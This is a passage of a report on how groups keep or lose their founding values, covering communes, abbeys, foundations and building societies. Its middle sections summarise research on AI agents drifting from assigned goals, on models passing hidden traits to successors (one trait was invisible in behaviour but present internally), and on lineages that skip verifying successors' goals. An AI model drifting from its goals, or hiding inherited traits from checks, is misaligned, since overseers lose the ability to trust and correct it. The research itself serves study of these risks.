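But the participants had no stake in the norms they were passing on and faced no punishment for departing from them. MacNeil and Sherif expect political and religious attitudes to last much longer, sometimes for generations after they have stopped being useful. Their example is English spelling, which Norman-French scribes made needlessly difficult. Nearly everyone still follows it, and a writer who alone adopted more sensible spellings would just look ignorant.

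### How turnover wears a group down

A simple model shows how much teaching a group needs. Let d be the distance between the group's average values and those of the people it hires from. Each year the group replaces a fraction r of its staff, and newcomers absorb a fraction a of the difference. The distance a year later is

d′ = (1 − r) × d + r × a × d = [1 − r(1 − a)] × d

If the group replaces 10% of its staff each year and newcomers close 80% of the gap between their own goals and the group's, the group loses 2% of its distinctiveness a year, and half is gone in about 34 years. If newcomers close only 50% of the gap, half is gone in about 14 years.

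| Share of the difference newcomers absorb | Years to lose half, 5% turnover | Years to lose half, 10% turnover | Years to lose half, 25% turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 | 14 | 5 |
| 80% | 69 | 34 | 14 |
| 95% | 277 | 138 | 55 |
| 99% | 1,386 | 693 | 277 |

Members would hardly notice a loss of 2% a year, and each cohort would think it had learned the group's values quite well. Christiano expected new staff to pull a long-lived foundation's values in this way. The hiring pool's values may also change, in which case the group's values follow after a delay.

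Rapid growth has the same effect as high turnover. If a group doubles its staff in a year and the newcomers absorb 80% of what sets it apart, it loses 10% of its distinctiveness at once, about as much as it would lose in five ordinary years. MacNeil and Sherif recall that enlisted men in the old United States Army addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). The first conscripts of the Second World War picked up the custom, but a year into the war only a few old-timers still used it. One reason was the influx of new men. Others were that civilians had no similar habit and that enlisted men now had a better chance of becoming officers.

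A group can slow its loss of distinctiveness by choosing recruits whose values are already closer to its own. If newcomers start halfway between the recruitment pool's values and the group's, and absorb 80% of the remaining difference, the group takes about 69 years to lose half its distinctiveness instead of 34. Selective recruiting gets harder as a group becomes more unusual or needs more people.

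A group can also teach newcomers from something that doesn't drift, such as a founding text. Suppose newcomers still absorb 80% of what they are taught, but half of the teaching comes from current members and half from the founders' unchanged values. The group then settles at two thirds of its original distinctiveness. A real text would preserve less, because members have to interpret it.

In the model, people who stay don't change, but the laboratory results suggest that they do. In MacNeil and Sherif's extreme groups, the average guess fell from 15.9 to 13.1 inches when one member in four was replaced. For replacement alone to cause that, the newcomer would have had to guess about 11 inches lower than the person who left, so the remaining members had probably lowered their guesses too. The moderate groups fit the model better. Their guesses moved roughly 12% of the remaining distance toward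 the natural norm each generation, as the model predicts if newcomers absorb about half the difference.

### AI agents that lose track of a goal

Groups of AI systems might avoid much of this, since a copy doesn't have to be taught, and error correction can keep its program intact. But an intact program can still stray from its goal during a long task, and developers keep replacing their models with newly trained ones. Some experiments measure drift within one run, which ends when someone restarts the program, and others measure drift between model generations.

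The best-known test of drift within a run is by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*. They had language models manage an imaginary investment fund and told them either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. No stock served both goals. They then gave the models emails and news stories containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to adopt it. A drift score of 0 meant that a model invested as faithfully as it did without this pressure, and 1 meant complete drift.

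When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling an agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

In another version, the agent had to make money first, then switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Christiano's patient altruists would have to make a similar switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch, even when the switch came after 64 quarters, but in the hardest conditions it failed to sell some of the old ones. The other agents were also worse at selling old investments than at choosing new ones.

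Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Filling the agent's record with meaningless text of the same length had little effect, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main problem. Replacing the agent's own earlier actions with nonsense caused more drift as the nonsense got longer. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern is in their record, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

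In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Almost all of these models kept to their goal for 30 quarters under pressure, but several continued in the wrong direction when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Some recognised the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the tests. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents ranked patients instead of trading stocks, most of the models recovered well.

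In these takeovers, the new agent is like a manager who inherits a file with the official goal at the top of the first page, followed by hundreds of pages of what everyone actually did. Conversely, when Menon and colleagues reversed the official goal partway through a run, the standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 kept pursuing the old one. An agent that follows precedent will follow bad precedents as well as good ones, and its founders may not be able to correct it by changing its instructions.

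Longer runs don't always show a steady decline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, discusses a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but each sometimes fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. The meltdowns were not clearly connected to running out of memory. According to the survey, an agent that compresses its records to save space may also leave out the limits on what it is allowed to do.

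*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) uses the term commitment drift for cases where a goal disappears from an agent's later working material. In binding drift, the goal is still there but is no longer connected to the thing it is about. Suppose someone tells an agent never to delete a client's archive. If the agent's summary leaves out the rule, that is commitment drift. If the summary includes the rule but the agent doesn't recognise that the folder it is about to empty is the archive, that is binding drift. Repeating the rule would fix only the first mistake. A church has a similar problem when it recites a commandment without recognising the cases it covers.

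### Traits passed from one model to the next

Models increasingly learn from text written by other models. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits the text never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model to be obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed everything but the numbers and trained a second model on them. The second model sometimes showed a preference for cats too. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), later work has also transferred harmful tendencies this way.

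Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In their experiments, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the standard instruction that opened each conversation. In one case, models trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that instruction and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation on OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains them for customers.

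Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait through ten generations of models. They trained three copies of a small model to prefer owls. Each copy wrote number sequences, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They then repeated the process with each new model. The original model never mentioned owls, while the three copies trained to prefer them did so in every answer. The next generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. After the first step, each generation lost about a tenth of what remained. The turnover model gives the same rate of loss if a group replaces everyone at once and newcomers absorb 90% of the difference. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages because their first models produced plenty of usable numbers, so a typical lineage might lose the trait sooner.

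Vo and colleagues' other result matters more for checking a successor's goals. When they removed the standard opening instruction, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still showed the shift toward owls on every question. Adding the shift from one of these models to the original model made the original mention owls, even without the instruction. A tester who looked only at the tenth generation's behavior would have concluded that the trait was gone.

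Traits can also pass through ordinary text. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, 2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or contempt for humanity, and trained each generation on its predecessor's answers or documents. The traits mostly faded or held steady, in one case for 20 generations. They grew markedly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials with documents. This growth was easy to disrupt. In one experiment with chat answers, a superstitious optimism grew stronger when the first model learned from 24 examples but nearly disappeared when it learned from 26. Models whose traits grew stronger tended to become incoherent, and one eventually answered almost entirely in lucky emojis.

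In those experiments, every generation began as a fresh copy of the same original model. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) uses the same design for chains of models that pass on text, to separate damage to the text from changes in the model. It compares this design to experiments in which every human learner starts with the same expectations. Results were different when Roe and colleagues kept training one model to prefer its own latest answers to the original model's. The model's traits then reliably grew stronger. Restarting from the original at each step mostly prevented this. A lineage may therefore keep its goals better by going back to a trusted ancestor than by continuing to modify its newest member.

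Commercial models are harder to treat as lineages, because companies decide anew what to teach each one. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that the measured values of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families became more concentrated with successive releases. Values may be settling, or developers may have become better at getting the behaviour they want, or have come to want similar things. *Value Drifts* (2025) finds that models acquire most of their values early in supervised fine-tuning, when they learn to imitate example answers, and that different sets of examples produce different values. Later training on people's preferences had little effect, unlike in Roe and colleagues' experiment, probably because the preference data pushed less consistently toward one trait. So whoever picks the examples may influence a model's values more than its predecessors do.

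### Why perfect fidelity might be a handicap

A 2022 essay on whether competition will stop shaping values argues that even if a group could make sure its successors shared its goals, doing so might put it at a disadvantage. The reason, which Carlsmith also gave, is that agents that don't care what their successors value don't have to spend resources checking them.

The essay gives the example of a devout person who avoids new ideas in case they weaken her faith, and so misses what she could learn from them. Similarly, an empire that refuses to found colonies because they may rebel will stay small, and some colonies that did rebel became so powerful that they spread much of the parent country's culture. But an agent whose successors share nothing with it leaves nothing of itself behind, so the essay concludes that selection favours some intermediate level of stability.

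An invented example shows where that level lies. A careless lineage doubles every generation, but 2% of its successors turn out to have other goals, so the number who share the founder's goals grows by a factor of 1.96. A careful lineage loses only 0.1%, but checking slows its growth. If checking lowers its growth factor from 2 to 1.94, the number who share the founder's goals grows by a factor of 1.938, and the careless lineage wins. If checking lowers it only to 1.98, that number grows by a factor of 1.978, and the careful lineage wins. Checking is worthwhile as long as it prevents more loss than it causes.

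After 34 generations, only half of the descendants of the careless lineage's founder would share her goals, but that half would number in the billions. She should accept the drift if she wants as many like-minded descendants as possible, but not if she is afraid of what the other half might do.

### Six replies, and the weakest of them

The author of the essay isn't confident that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely, but gives it a probability of at least 30%. The essay answers six arguments for expecting it to stop:

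- AI systems may store their goals separately from the rest of their minds. The essay replies that current systems are too messy for this, and that preserving a component labelled "goals" doesn't guarantee that the system will go on pursuing the same things.
- Any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so agents with every kind of goal could compete equally well. The reply is that such agents may be possible without being equally likely to arise, because some goals are harder to build into a successor.
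- AI systems won't die of old age, and they will be able to copy themselves and read each other's minds. The essay answers that human values don't change only because of biology. The most powerful societies today are not the ones that impose their values most strictly, and AI systems may be less stable than people in some ways because they can alter their minds more.
- Agents without consistent goals waste resources, so competition should favour agents that pursue fixed goals and protect them. But wanting power for a broad range of successors is also a consistent goal, and an easier one to achieve.
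- One power may come to rule everyone and end competition. The essay doubts that this will happen, especially once settlers are leaving at close to the speed of light. Even then the ruler's own parts would compete, and a ruler that suppressed all internal competition might decay.
- Values may have been unstable because agents understood the world badly, in which case better understanding should settle them. The reply is that understanding has costs too, so a competitor may do better to stop learning and start seizing resources. There may also be logical limits on how well a mind can understand another as complex as itself.

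The reply about copying and mind-reading is the weakest, at least in its use of history. Powerful societies differ from weak ones in wealth, geography, science and much else, so their tolerance may have little to do with their success. Strictness also takes a lot of resources for human rulers because they can't read minds or copy loyal citizens. AI might remove those limits, so we can't tell from human history whether strictness would still take a lot of resources without them.

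Exact copying reverses the result in the invented example. A lineage that grows by copying one trusted mind has almost nothing to check, so its goals can spread by a factor of nearly 2, more than the careless lineage's 1.96. The copies might still drift as they work, but the lineage could restart them from the original.

The other half of the reply, that AI systems can alter their minds more than people can, is stronger. Suppose a lineage adopts a new kind of mind that multiplies by 2.2 per generation, but 5% of the successors have the wrong goals. The number of successors with the founder's goals grows by a factor of 2.09, and the lineage that only makes exact copies falls behind. A third lineage could adopt the new design and check it thoroughly. If checking reduced its growth to 2.15 and the share of successors with the wrong goals to 0.1%, it would outgrow both. If checking cut its growth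 to 2.05, it would fall behind the lineage that adopted the new design without thorough checks.

The argument therefore depends on how much effort it takes to verify an unfamiliar mind's goals, which nobody knows yet. The silent owl preference suggests that watching behaviour, the easiest check, can miss what a successor has inherited.

The disadvantage of keeping goals stable may also vary with time and place. The essay speculates that low stability helps most near unclaimed resources, such as empty solar systems or newly discovered designs for minds, because reckless agents have the most to gain there and new designs are hardest to check. If so, goals would change fastest at the edge of Hanson's expanding civilisation and during periods of rapid invention, and careful lineages would do better where growth had slowed and little was left to try.

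## What long-lived organisations kept and what they lost

In the turnover model, a group with moderate turnover took about 34 years to lose half of what set it apart. Most companies don't last that long. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009, and estimated that half disappear within about 10 to 12 years. At that rate, roughly one in eight would still exist after 34 years.

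A company that has been on the stock market for forty years is about as likely to disappear next year as one that has been there for five. This may be because companies have usually survived their most dangerous years before they join it. *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022), which uses yearly groups of more than 500,000 start-ups, finds that the death rate falls for the first 20 to 30 years.

A company that disappears has not necessarily failed, though. Daepp and colleagues count a company as dead when it stops reporting sales. Mergers and takeovers caused 45% of these deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation only 8%. A brewery that sells itself to a larger one may go on making the same beer in the same building. Figures on lifetimes mostly measure how long an organisation's name lasts, which may be longer or shorter than its rules and purpose last.

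### Why survivors mislead

When Daepp and colleagues left out companies that were still alive in 2009, their estimate of the half-life fell to about seven years, because this removed the longest-lived companies. The early part of their database seems to have the opposite problem of missing short-lived companies, since every company already in it in 1950 lasted at least 19 more years.

Anyone who studies only survivors will overestimate how long organisations last, and may also credit their survival to whatever they have in common. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021), only 19 of 1,513 British companies survived the 70 years from 1948. A constant death rate with a half-life of about 11 years, close to the North American figure, would leave the same number, so the 19 could just have been lucky. Even if all of them had a written mission statement, we would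 learn little without knowing how many of the other 1,494 had one too.

Luck can't explain how long some organisations have lasted. At any of the death rates that Daepp and colleagues estimated for listed companies, fewer than one company in 100 million would last 1,400 years. Yet the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, founded in 578, went into liquidation only in 2006. Some organisations must face much lower risks than listed companies do.

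### When the organisation becomes the goal

Sociologists use the term goal displacement when an organisation replaces its stated purpose with another, often its own survival or growth. The sociologist Robert Michels, a disillusioned socialist, gave the classic account in *Political Parties* (1911). His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which called for democracy and the end of capitalism.

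Hundreds of thousands of members can't run a party by meeting in a hall, so they hire officials. The officials learn about law, finance and procedure, and they control the party's newspapers and funds. Most members are glad to leave the work to them. Many of the officials were once manual workers and would have to return to the factory if they lost their posts or the government banned the party. They therefore avoid anything that might endanger the organisation, including the revolution the party was supposed to bring about. Michels thought something like this happened in every large organisation and called it the "iron law of oligarchy".

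In August 1914 the German Social Democratic Party's members of parliament voted to fund the war, after years of party resolutions against war. Fear of a ban was one motive, as Robert Michels would have expected. But many ordinary members were patriotic and believed that Russia was the aggressor, so the leaders may have been following them. The party lost its revolutionary purpose and formally gave up Marxism in 1959, but it still exists under the same name.

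*Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an exception to Michels's iron law, an American printers' union in which two organised parties competed for office and regularly defeated each other. Printers were well paid and respected, so a leader who lost an election could return to printing without much hardship. The case counts against the law but supports Michels's explanation for it, since officials cling to office less when they have less to lose.

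In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick described a different way that an organisation's goals can be displaced. Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, supply electricity and improve the land in a poor part of the American South. To win over suspicious local powers, the authority ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges and their county agents, who were close to an organisation of better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, by which an organisation brings outsiders into its decisions to protect itself from them.

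The authority absorbed local groups and gained local support for its dams and power stations, but those groups changed what it did. Its agricultural staff sided with their allies against federal agencies that were trying to help poor tenant farmers and conserve soil. The authority also stopped buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use.

If the authority existed mainly to supply electricity, it arguably made a sensible bargain by giving up a lesser goal to protect a greater one. We also can't tell from Selznick's case what would have happened without the alliance; the authority might have kept all its goals but lost its funding.

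In *The Volunteers* (1957), David Sills studied the polio foundation mentioned at the start of this report. The foundation had paid for much of the work on the Salk vaccine, which a huge trial showed to be effective in 1955. It still had thousands of local chapters and a famous annual appeal, but polio was about to vanish. Sills found that many volunteers valued the organisation for its own sake and already saw it as more than a polio charity, and he expected it to find a new cause. In 1958 it turned to birth defects and arthritis. Now called the March of Dimes, after its old appeal, it works mainly for the health of mothers and babies.

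This differs from the German case, because the foundation took up new goals after largely achieving its old one. The Townsend movement, which campaigned in the 1930s for a generous pension for every American over 60, did not manage such a change. After Social Security took away most of its appeal, its remaining clubs turned to social events and selling vitamins, and the movement faded away.

These cases are good evidence of how displacement happens, but not of how often. Sociologists wrote about them because something interesting had gone wrong or changed, and people write fewer books about a charity that does the same work for eighty years.

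### A founder who left few instructions

Donors sometimes try to control an organisation's goals after their deaths. Henry Ford wrote in 1922 that professional charity did more harm than good, and he preferred to give people work. But when his son Edsel set up the Ford Foundation in 1936, its charter mentioned only scientific, educational and charitable purposes, "all for the public welfare". Tax was an important reason for creating it. The largest estates faced a tax of up to 70%, and the family could avoid most of it and keep control of the car company by leaving non-voting shares to the foundation.

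The Ford Foundation at first gave mainly to Henry Ford's hospital and museum. After Henry and his son Edsel died, it became the richest foundation in the world and adopted a programme that covered world peace, democracy, education and the economy. By the late 1960s it was also paying for civil rights groups and public-interest lawyers. Henry's grandson, Henry Ford II, resigned from the board in 1976. In his letter he called the foundation a creature of capitalism and complained that its work, and the universities it supported, showed little recognition of this.

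Critics often cite the letter as evidence that professional staff had taken control of Ford's money, but the letter also denied that foundation officials were all socialists. Ford would probably have disliked much of what the foundation paid for, but he never wrote down what it should do, and his grandson was leading it when it adopted the broad programme.

The foundation has kept its name. It has arguably never broken its charter, because the charter rules out almost nothing. A founding text can slow value drift only if it records the founder's values.

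### Abbeys that lasted for centuries

Benedictine monks have a much more demanding text, the sixth-century Rule of St Benedict. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers the histories of all 133 Benedictine abbeys for men that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. These lasted 604 years on average. Excluding the years before 1000 and temporary closures, and counting a refounded abbey as a new one, gives an average of 463 years across 150 foundations.

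| What happened | Foundations | Average life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Still open in 2008 | 25 | 287 |
| Outside forces closed it | 79 | 568 |
| Closed voluntarily | 6 | 540 |
| Mismanagement | 20 | 387 |
| Became a collegiate church | 11 | 313 |
| Hostile takeover or other loss of control | 9 | 325 |

Rost and colleagues blame bad governance for the closures in the last three rows, 40 foundations in all. Together the 150 foundations lasted about 69,000 years, so there was about one such closure for every 1,700 years of monastic life. Internal and external causes are hard to separate, however. Weissenohe in Bavaria closed during the Reformation, but it was already in debt, badly disciplined and short of recruits.

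Rost and colleagues credit the abbeys' stability to how they choose and supervise people. A candidate lives with the monks for a few months, spends a year as a novice and then takes temporary vows for three years. The monks then vote on whether to admit him for life. They also elect the abbot. Every four or five years, delegates from the wider group of abbeys visit to inspect the accounts, interview the monks and look for abuses of authority.

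None of this prevented drift. Some abbots, and sometimes whole communities, lived in luxury. The eleven abbeys that became collegiate churches changed more permanently, because their clergy could now own private property. Ellwangen made this change in 1460. It survived and continued its worship until 1802, but its members had given up a central part of the Rule.

Other abbeys closed and later returned to the Rule. Neresheim closed in 1802 and reopened in 1920, after all its former monks had died. The new monks could revive the old way of life from the written Rule and the example of abbeys elsewhere that still followed it, much as a damaged copy can be repaired from intact ones. But copies kept close together can be lost together, as when governments closed dozens of abbeys in the region within a few years of Neresheim.

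The abbeys' impressive record doesn't show which of their practices mattered. All of them followed much the same Rule, and Rost and colleagues have no comparison group, such as another religious order or a set of medieval hospitals. The abbeys also owned land, had the protection of the Church and had no heirs to divide their property, all of which could also help explain their record. Rost and colleagues note that bad governance has closed no abbey since 1862, and they regard this as consistent with improved supervision. But at most about 25 abbeys were open in that period, so even at the old failure rate, only about two would have closed for this reason by 2008.

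### Costly rules in American communes

American communes are easier to compare because they had very different rules and many failed quickly. In a study of 143 communes from between 1776 and 1900, 63% of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones.

*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested whether strict rules could explain the difference, using the demands that 83 nineteenth-century communes made on their members, such as giving up alcohol, meat, private property or sex. According to the theory being tested, accepting such demands signals that a member is more likely to do their part, because someone who doesn't share the group's beliefs won't think a share of the harvest is worth the sacrifice. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but among secular communes extra demands made no clear difference. Religious communes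 also outlasted secular ones that made the same number of demands, so demands alone don't seem to hold a group together.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a rival explanation in a paper on costly displays. He argues that people learn more readily from those who visibly act on what they claim to believe. A child who sees her parents give up meat for their faith has better evidence that they mean it than one who only hears them pray. On Sosis and Bressler's account, costly rules work mainly by affecting who joins and stays, but if Henrich is right, they also help the group pass on its beliefs, which matters more for a community that depends on its own children for new members.

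Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a commune that collapses within six months has little time to make rules or record them.

The religious advantage is less clear among modern communes. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) followed 454 communes from 1995 to 2000. Religious communes survived more often than the others (86% compared with 78%), but the effect of religion was no longer statistically significant once the study controlled for age, size, land ownership and other differences. Communes that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving, and doubling the membership raised the odds by nearly 40%. Neither joining fees nor shared incomes made a significant difference.

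Bader and colleagues' conclusion that religion has no simple, direct effect on communes' survival seems too strong. In their full model, religious communes still had about 1.5 times the odds of surviving, compared with about 1.8 times before any adjustment. Missing data had cut the sample to 233, so the analysis could easily have failed to detect a real effect of that size. Adjusting for age may also hide part of the effect, because if religion helps communes survive, more of the religious ones will have reached an age at which communes rarely fail.

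Survivorship bias is a problem here too. Bader and colleagues left out another 96 communes that they could not trace, many of which had probably closed. Without those communes, 19% failed within five years. Counting them all as failures would raise the share to 33%.

Long-lived communes also survived in different ways. The Oneida Community in New York, which practised group marriage and shared its property, became a joint-stock company in 1881. It lost its original purpose, but the Oneida name was on cutlery for more than a century afterwards. The Shakers kept their purpose and their rules, including celibacy, and now have only a handful of members.

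### Why a church might gain from being strict

In two papers from 1992 and 1994, the economist Laurence Iannaccone explained how a rule that seems pointless could help a church. A service is better when other people sing, volunteer and give money, so people are tempted to attend without contributing. A strict rule can drive these free riders away.

Suppose that 60 members of a church each give it ten hours a month and another 40 give two, and that each member's benefit equals the average, 6.8. The church then bans alcohol. The ban lowers the committed members' benefit by only 2 each, since they rarely drink, but it would lower the half-hearted members' benefit by 12, so they leave. The average contribution rises to 10, which leaves each remaining member with a net benefit of 8. They are better off than before, even though nobody benefits from the ban itself. If the ban lowered their benefit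 by more than 3.2, they would be worse off, and Iannaccone agreed that a church can be too strict.

In American surveys, he found that members of strict denominations attended services more often and gave more of their income than members of liberal ones. He had predicted this, but it would also be true if devout people preferred strict churches. The growth of strict churches does not show that strictness attracts people either. Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde estimated in 2001 that birth rates explained about three quarters of the shift from mainline to conservative Protestantism among Americans born between 1903 and 1973.

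A successful church may struggle to stay strict. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, worried that his followers' hard work and thrift would make them rich, and that riches would weaken their religion. American Methodists did become more prosperous in the nineteenth century, and their church gradually relaxed its rules on dress and amusements, though it kept its name and much of its doctrine.

### Equality and exit in the kibbutzim

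The kibbutzim are Jewish collective settlements that began in Ottoman Palestine around 1910. For most of the twentieth century, each kibbutz shared its income more or less equally among its members, whatever work they did. The kibbutzim tried to keep this rule, but it gave many members a reason to leave. An engineer could earn much more in Tel Aviv, while someone with few skills had a strong reason to stay.

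The economist Ran Abramitzky asked why the kibbutz system lasted so long. He found that the communities screened applicants and put social pressure on people who shirked. They also owned nearly everything in common, so members who left gave up their share of the housing, the farm and the factory. These measures only partly worked. Israeli census records from 1983 and 1995 show that educated and skilled members were more likely to leave.

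In 1985 the Israeli government brought hyperinflation under control, partly through high interest rates, and many kibbutzim were left with debts they couldn't pay. Living standards fell, so members had less to lose by leaving. From the late 1990s, kibbutzim began to pay people according to their work, and within about fifteen years nearly three quarters had done so. Abramitzky found that richer kibbutzim and those with a stronger socialist ideology were more likely to keep equal sharing.

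This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between survivors, because the shock came from outside and hit some kibbutzim harder than others. But kibbutzim with poor managers or ambitious plans had probably taken on more debt, and they might have changed their rules anyway. Belief in equality had also weakened among members who had grown up on a kibbutz instead of choosing to join one, as one would expect if parents pass on their ideals imperfectly.

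Nearly all kibbutzim still exist. Most have given up equal pay, though many of those tax higher earners to support poorer members. Whether their purpose has survived depends on whether it was equality itself or a community whose members look after one another.

### Do these practices cause persistence?

The abbeys, the kibbutzim and many communes selected their members. The turnover model gives good reason to expect selective entry to help, but the direct evidence is thinner. In Bader and colleagues' sample, 88% of communes with a joining fee survived, compared with 83% of those without one, a difference that could easily be chance. A fee may be a poor filter, though, because it tests whether people have money more than whether they share the group's goals.

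There is better evidence that demanding sacrifices from members helps a group, but it comes mostly from religious groups. The secular communes in Sosis and Bressler's sample got no clear benefit from such demands, so a company or a political movement can't assume that hardship will make its members loyal.

Written rules alone don't explain much because they are so common. The German Social Democrats had a detailed programme, and the Ford Foundation has a charter. Unlike either of these, the Rule of St Benedict sets out what each member must do every day, which makes it easier to notice when someone stops following it.

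Outside inspection might be especially useful against the drift Michels described, because visitors from another abbey don't owe their posts to the abbot they are inspecting. But it has the weakest evidence of the four. Of the long-lived groups described here, only the abbeys clearly relied on it, and Rost and colleagues don't compare inspected abbeys with uninspected ones.

A more convincing test would follow similar groups, including those that died out, after something outside their control had changed their rules. The Second Vatican Council came close to providing such a test in the 1960s, when it relaxed many of the Catholic Church's demands on monks, nuns and ordinary believers. The United States had about 180,000 nuns in 1965 and fewer than half as many by 2000. Iannaccone and others attribute the decline to the Church asking less of people while also giving them less in return. But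 many other careers opened to women in the same years, and they no longer had to enter a convent to run a school or a hospital.

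## Do cautious commitments last when rivals do not share them?

Everyone in a Benedictine abbey lives under the same Rule. Many other promises of restraint are more vulnerable, because people who never made them can take whatever the others leave. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that separates the effect of good intentions from the effect of a rule that binds everyone.

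### Five people and a shared pool

Each pool held 100 units, and each of five people could take up to 20 of them for money. If they took no more than 50 in all, the pool refilled and five new people faced the same choice. If they took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance of another. Participants gained nothing from the units they left, so a purely selfish person would take 20.

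When Hauser and colleagues let people take what they wanted from a shared pool, 68% took 10 units or fewer, which is a fair share. But only 4 of the 18 pools passed to a second group were still full, and none were full by the fourth group. In most groups, a minority of heavy users depleted the pool. In another version, each person proposed an amount and everyone received the median. The researchers also tested a vote that bound only three of the five people, while the other two took what they wanted.

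| Rule | First groups that preserved the pool | All groups that preserved the pool |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | 20% | 6% |
| Vote binds three of five | 70% | 32% |
| Vote binds all five | 100% | 100% |

The last column counts a group that inherited an empty pool as a failure.

Rough arithmetic shows why the full vote worked so well. Suppose restrained people take exactly 10 units and everyone else takes 20. Without a vote, all five members have to be restrained. If 68% of people are, that happens in only about 15% of groups. With a vote, three are enough, which raises the figure to 81%. The vote also made people more restrained. Under it, 88% proposed 10 units or fewer, perhaps because they didn't have to worry that others would take advantage of their restraint. At that rate, about 99% of groups have a restrained majority.

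When the vote bound only three people in five, it often failed because one heavy user outside it could empty the pool. Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games by drawing at random from the decisions people had made. After 15 generations, 84% of pools were still full if the vote bound everyone, but only 1.5% if it bound three in five.

Voting can't restrain a group if most of its members don't want restraint, and Hauser and colleagues point out that selfish voters would choose to empty the pool. Restraint was also harder to sustain when it required a larger sacrifice. When a group could safely take only 30 units instead of 50, full voting preserved the pool 71% of the time. The stakes were small, at most a dollar each. The experiment tested whether restraint survives members who ignore it, but because the pools did not compete with one another, it can't show whether restrained groups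 lose ground to unrestrained ones.

Punishment worked well in Gürerk's experiment but seems less effective when cooperation benefits people who don't exist yet. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let members of each generation punish one another in a similar game, and this only partly sustained cooperation. A free rider who reformed in this game benefited only later groups, whereas one who reformed in Gürerk's experiment made the rest of their own group richer.

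### When members voted to cash in

British building societies inherited a pool of this kind, the large reserves they had built up over many decades. These mortgage lenders belong to their savers and borrowers instead of to shareholders. The UK Parliament's *Building Societies Act 1986* allowed a society to become an ordinary company if enough members agreed. Abbey National converted in 1989. According to Surf Wiki, eight more societies, which had held about two thirds of the sector's assets in 1994, gave up mutual ownership between 1995 and late 1999. Bradford & Bingley followed in 2000.

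Members voted for conversion mainly because it paid them. Suppose a society has a million members and reserves of £1.5 billion. Each member might get shares worth £1,500 if it converts, or slightly better interest rates worth £60 a year if it stays mutual. Ignoring interest on the windfall, a member would have to stay for 25 years to gain as much from mutuality. Earlier members had built up the reserves and later ones would have benefited from them, but only current members could vote. So a vote that bound everyone, the rule that saved Hauser's pools, let current members take the reserves for themselves.

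The voters also changed. Surf Wiki describes "carpetbaggers", people who deposited £100 or so in the hope of a payout, and notes that neither Conservative nor Labour governments obstructed them. They had little reason to care how the society would treat savers in twenty years. *Having a stake in the future* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) found that people generally left more for the next generation when they had a 50% chance of belonging to it. Members were tempted to cash out long before the 1986 law. Co-op News describes an early retail co-operative in Brighton that dissolved because its members could see the short-term gain from selling its assets.

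Competition is the usual explanation for why building societies converted to shareholder ownership. Banks had moved into mortgages, and the societies' managers argued that they needed shareholders' capital to keep up. Stephens (2001), in *Building Societies Demutualisation in the UK*, rejects the idea that mutual ownership had become redundant. He argues that changes in the industry gave lenders a choice of strategies and made conversion necessary only in the few cases where a larger company took over a small society. Mortgage Solutions (2003) adds that a 1997 law removed most limits on what societies could do, and reports little evidence that shareholder pressure made lenders more efficient.

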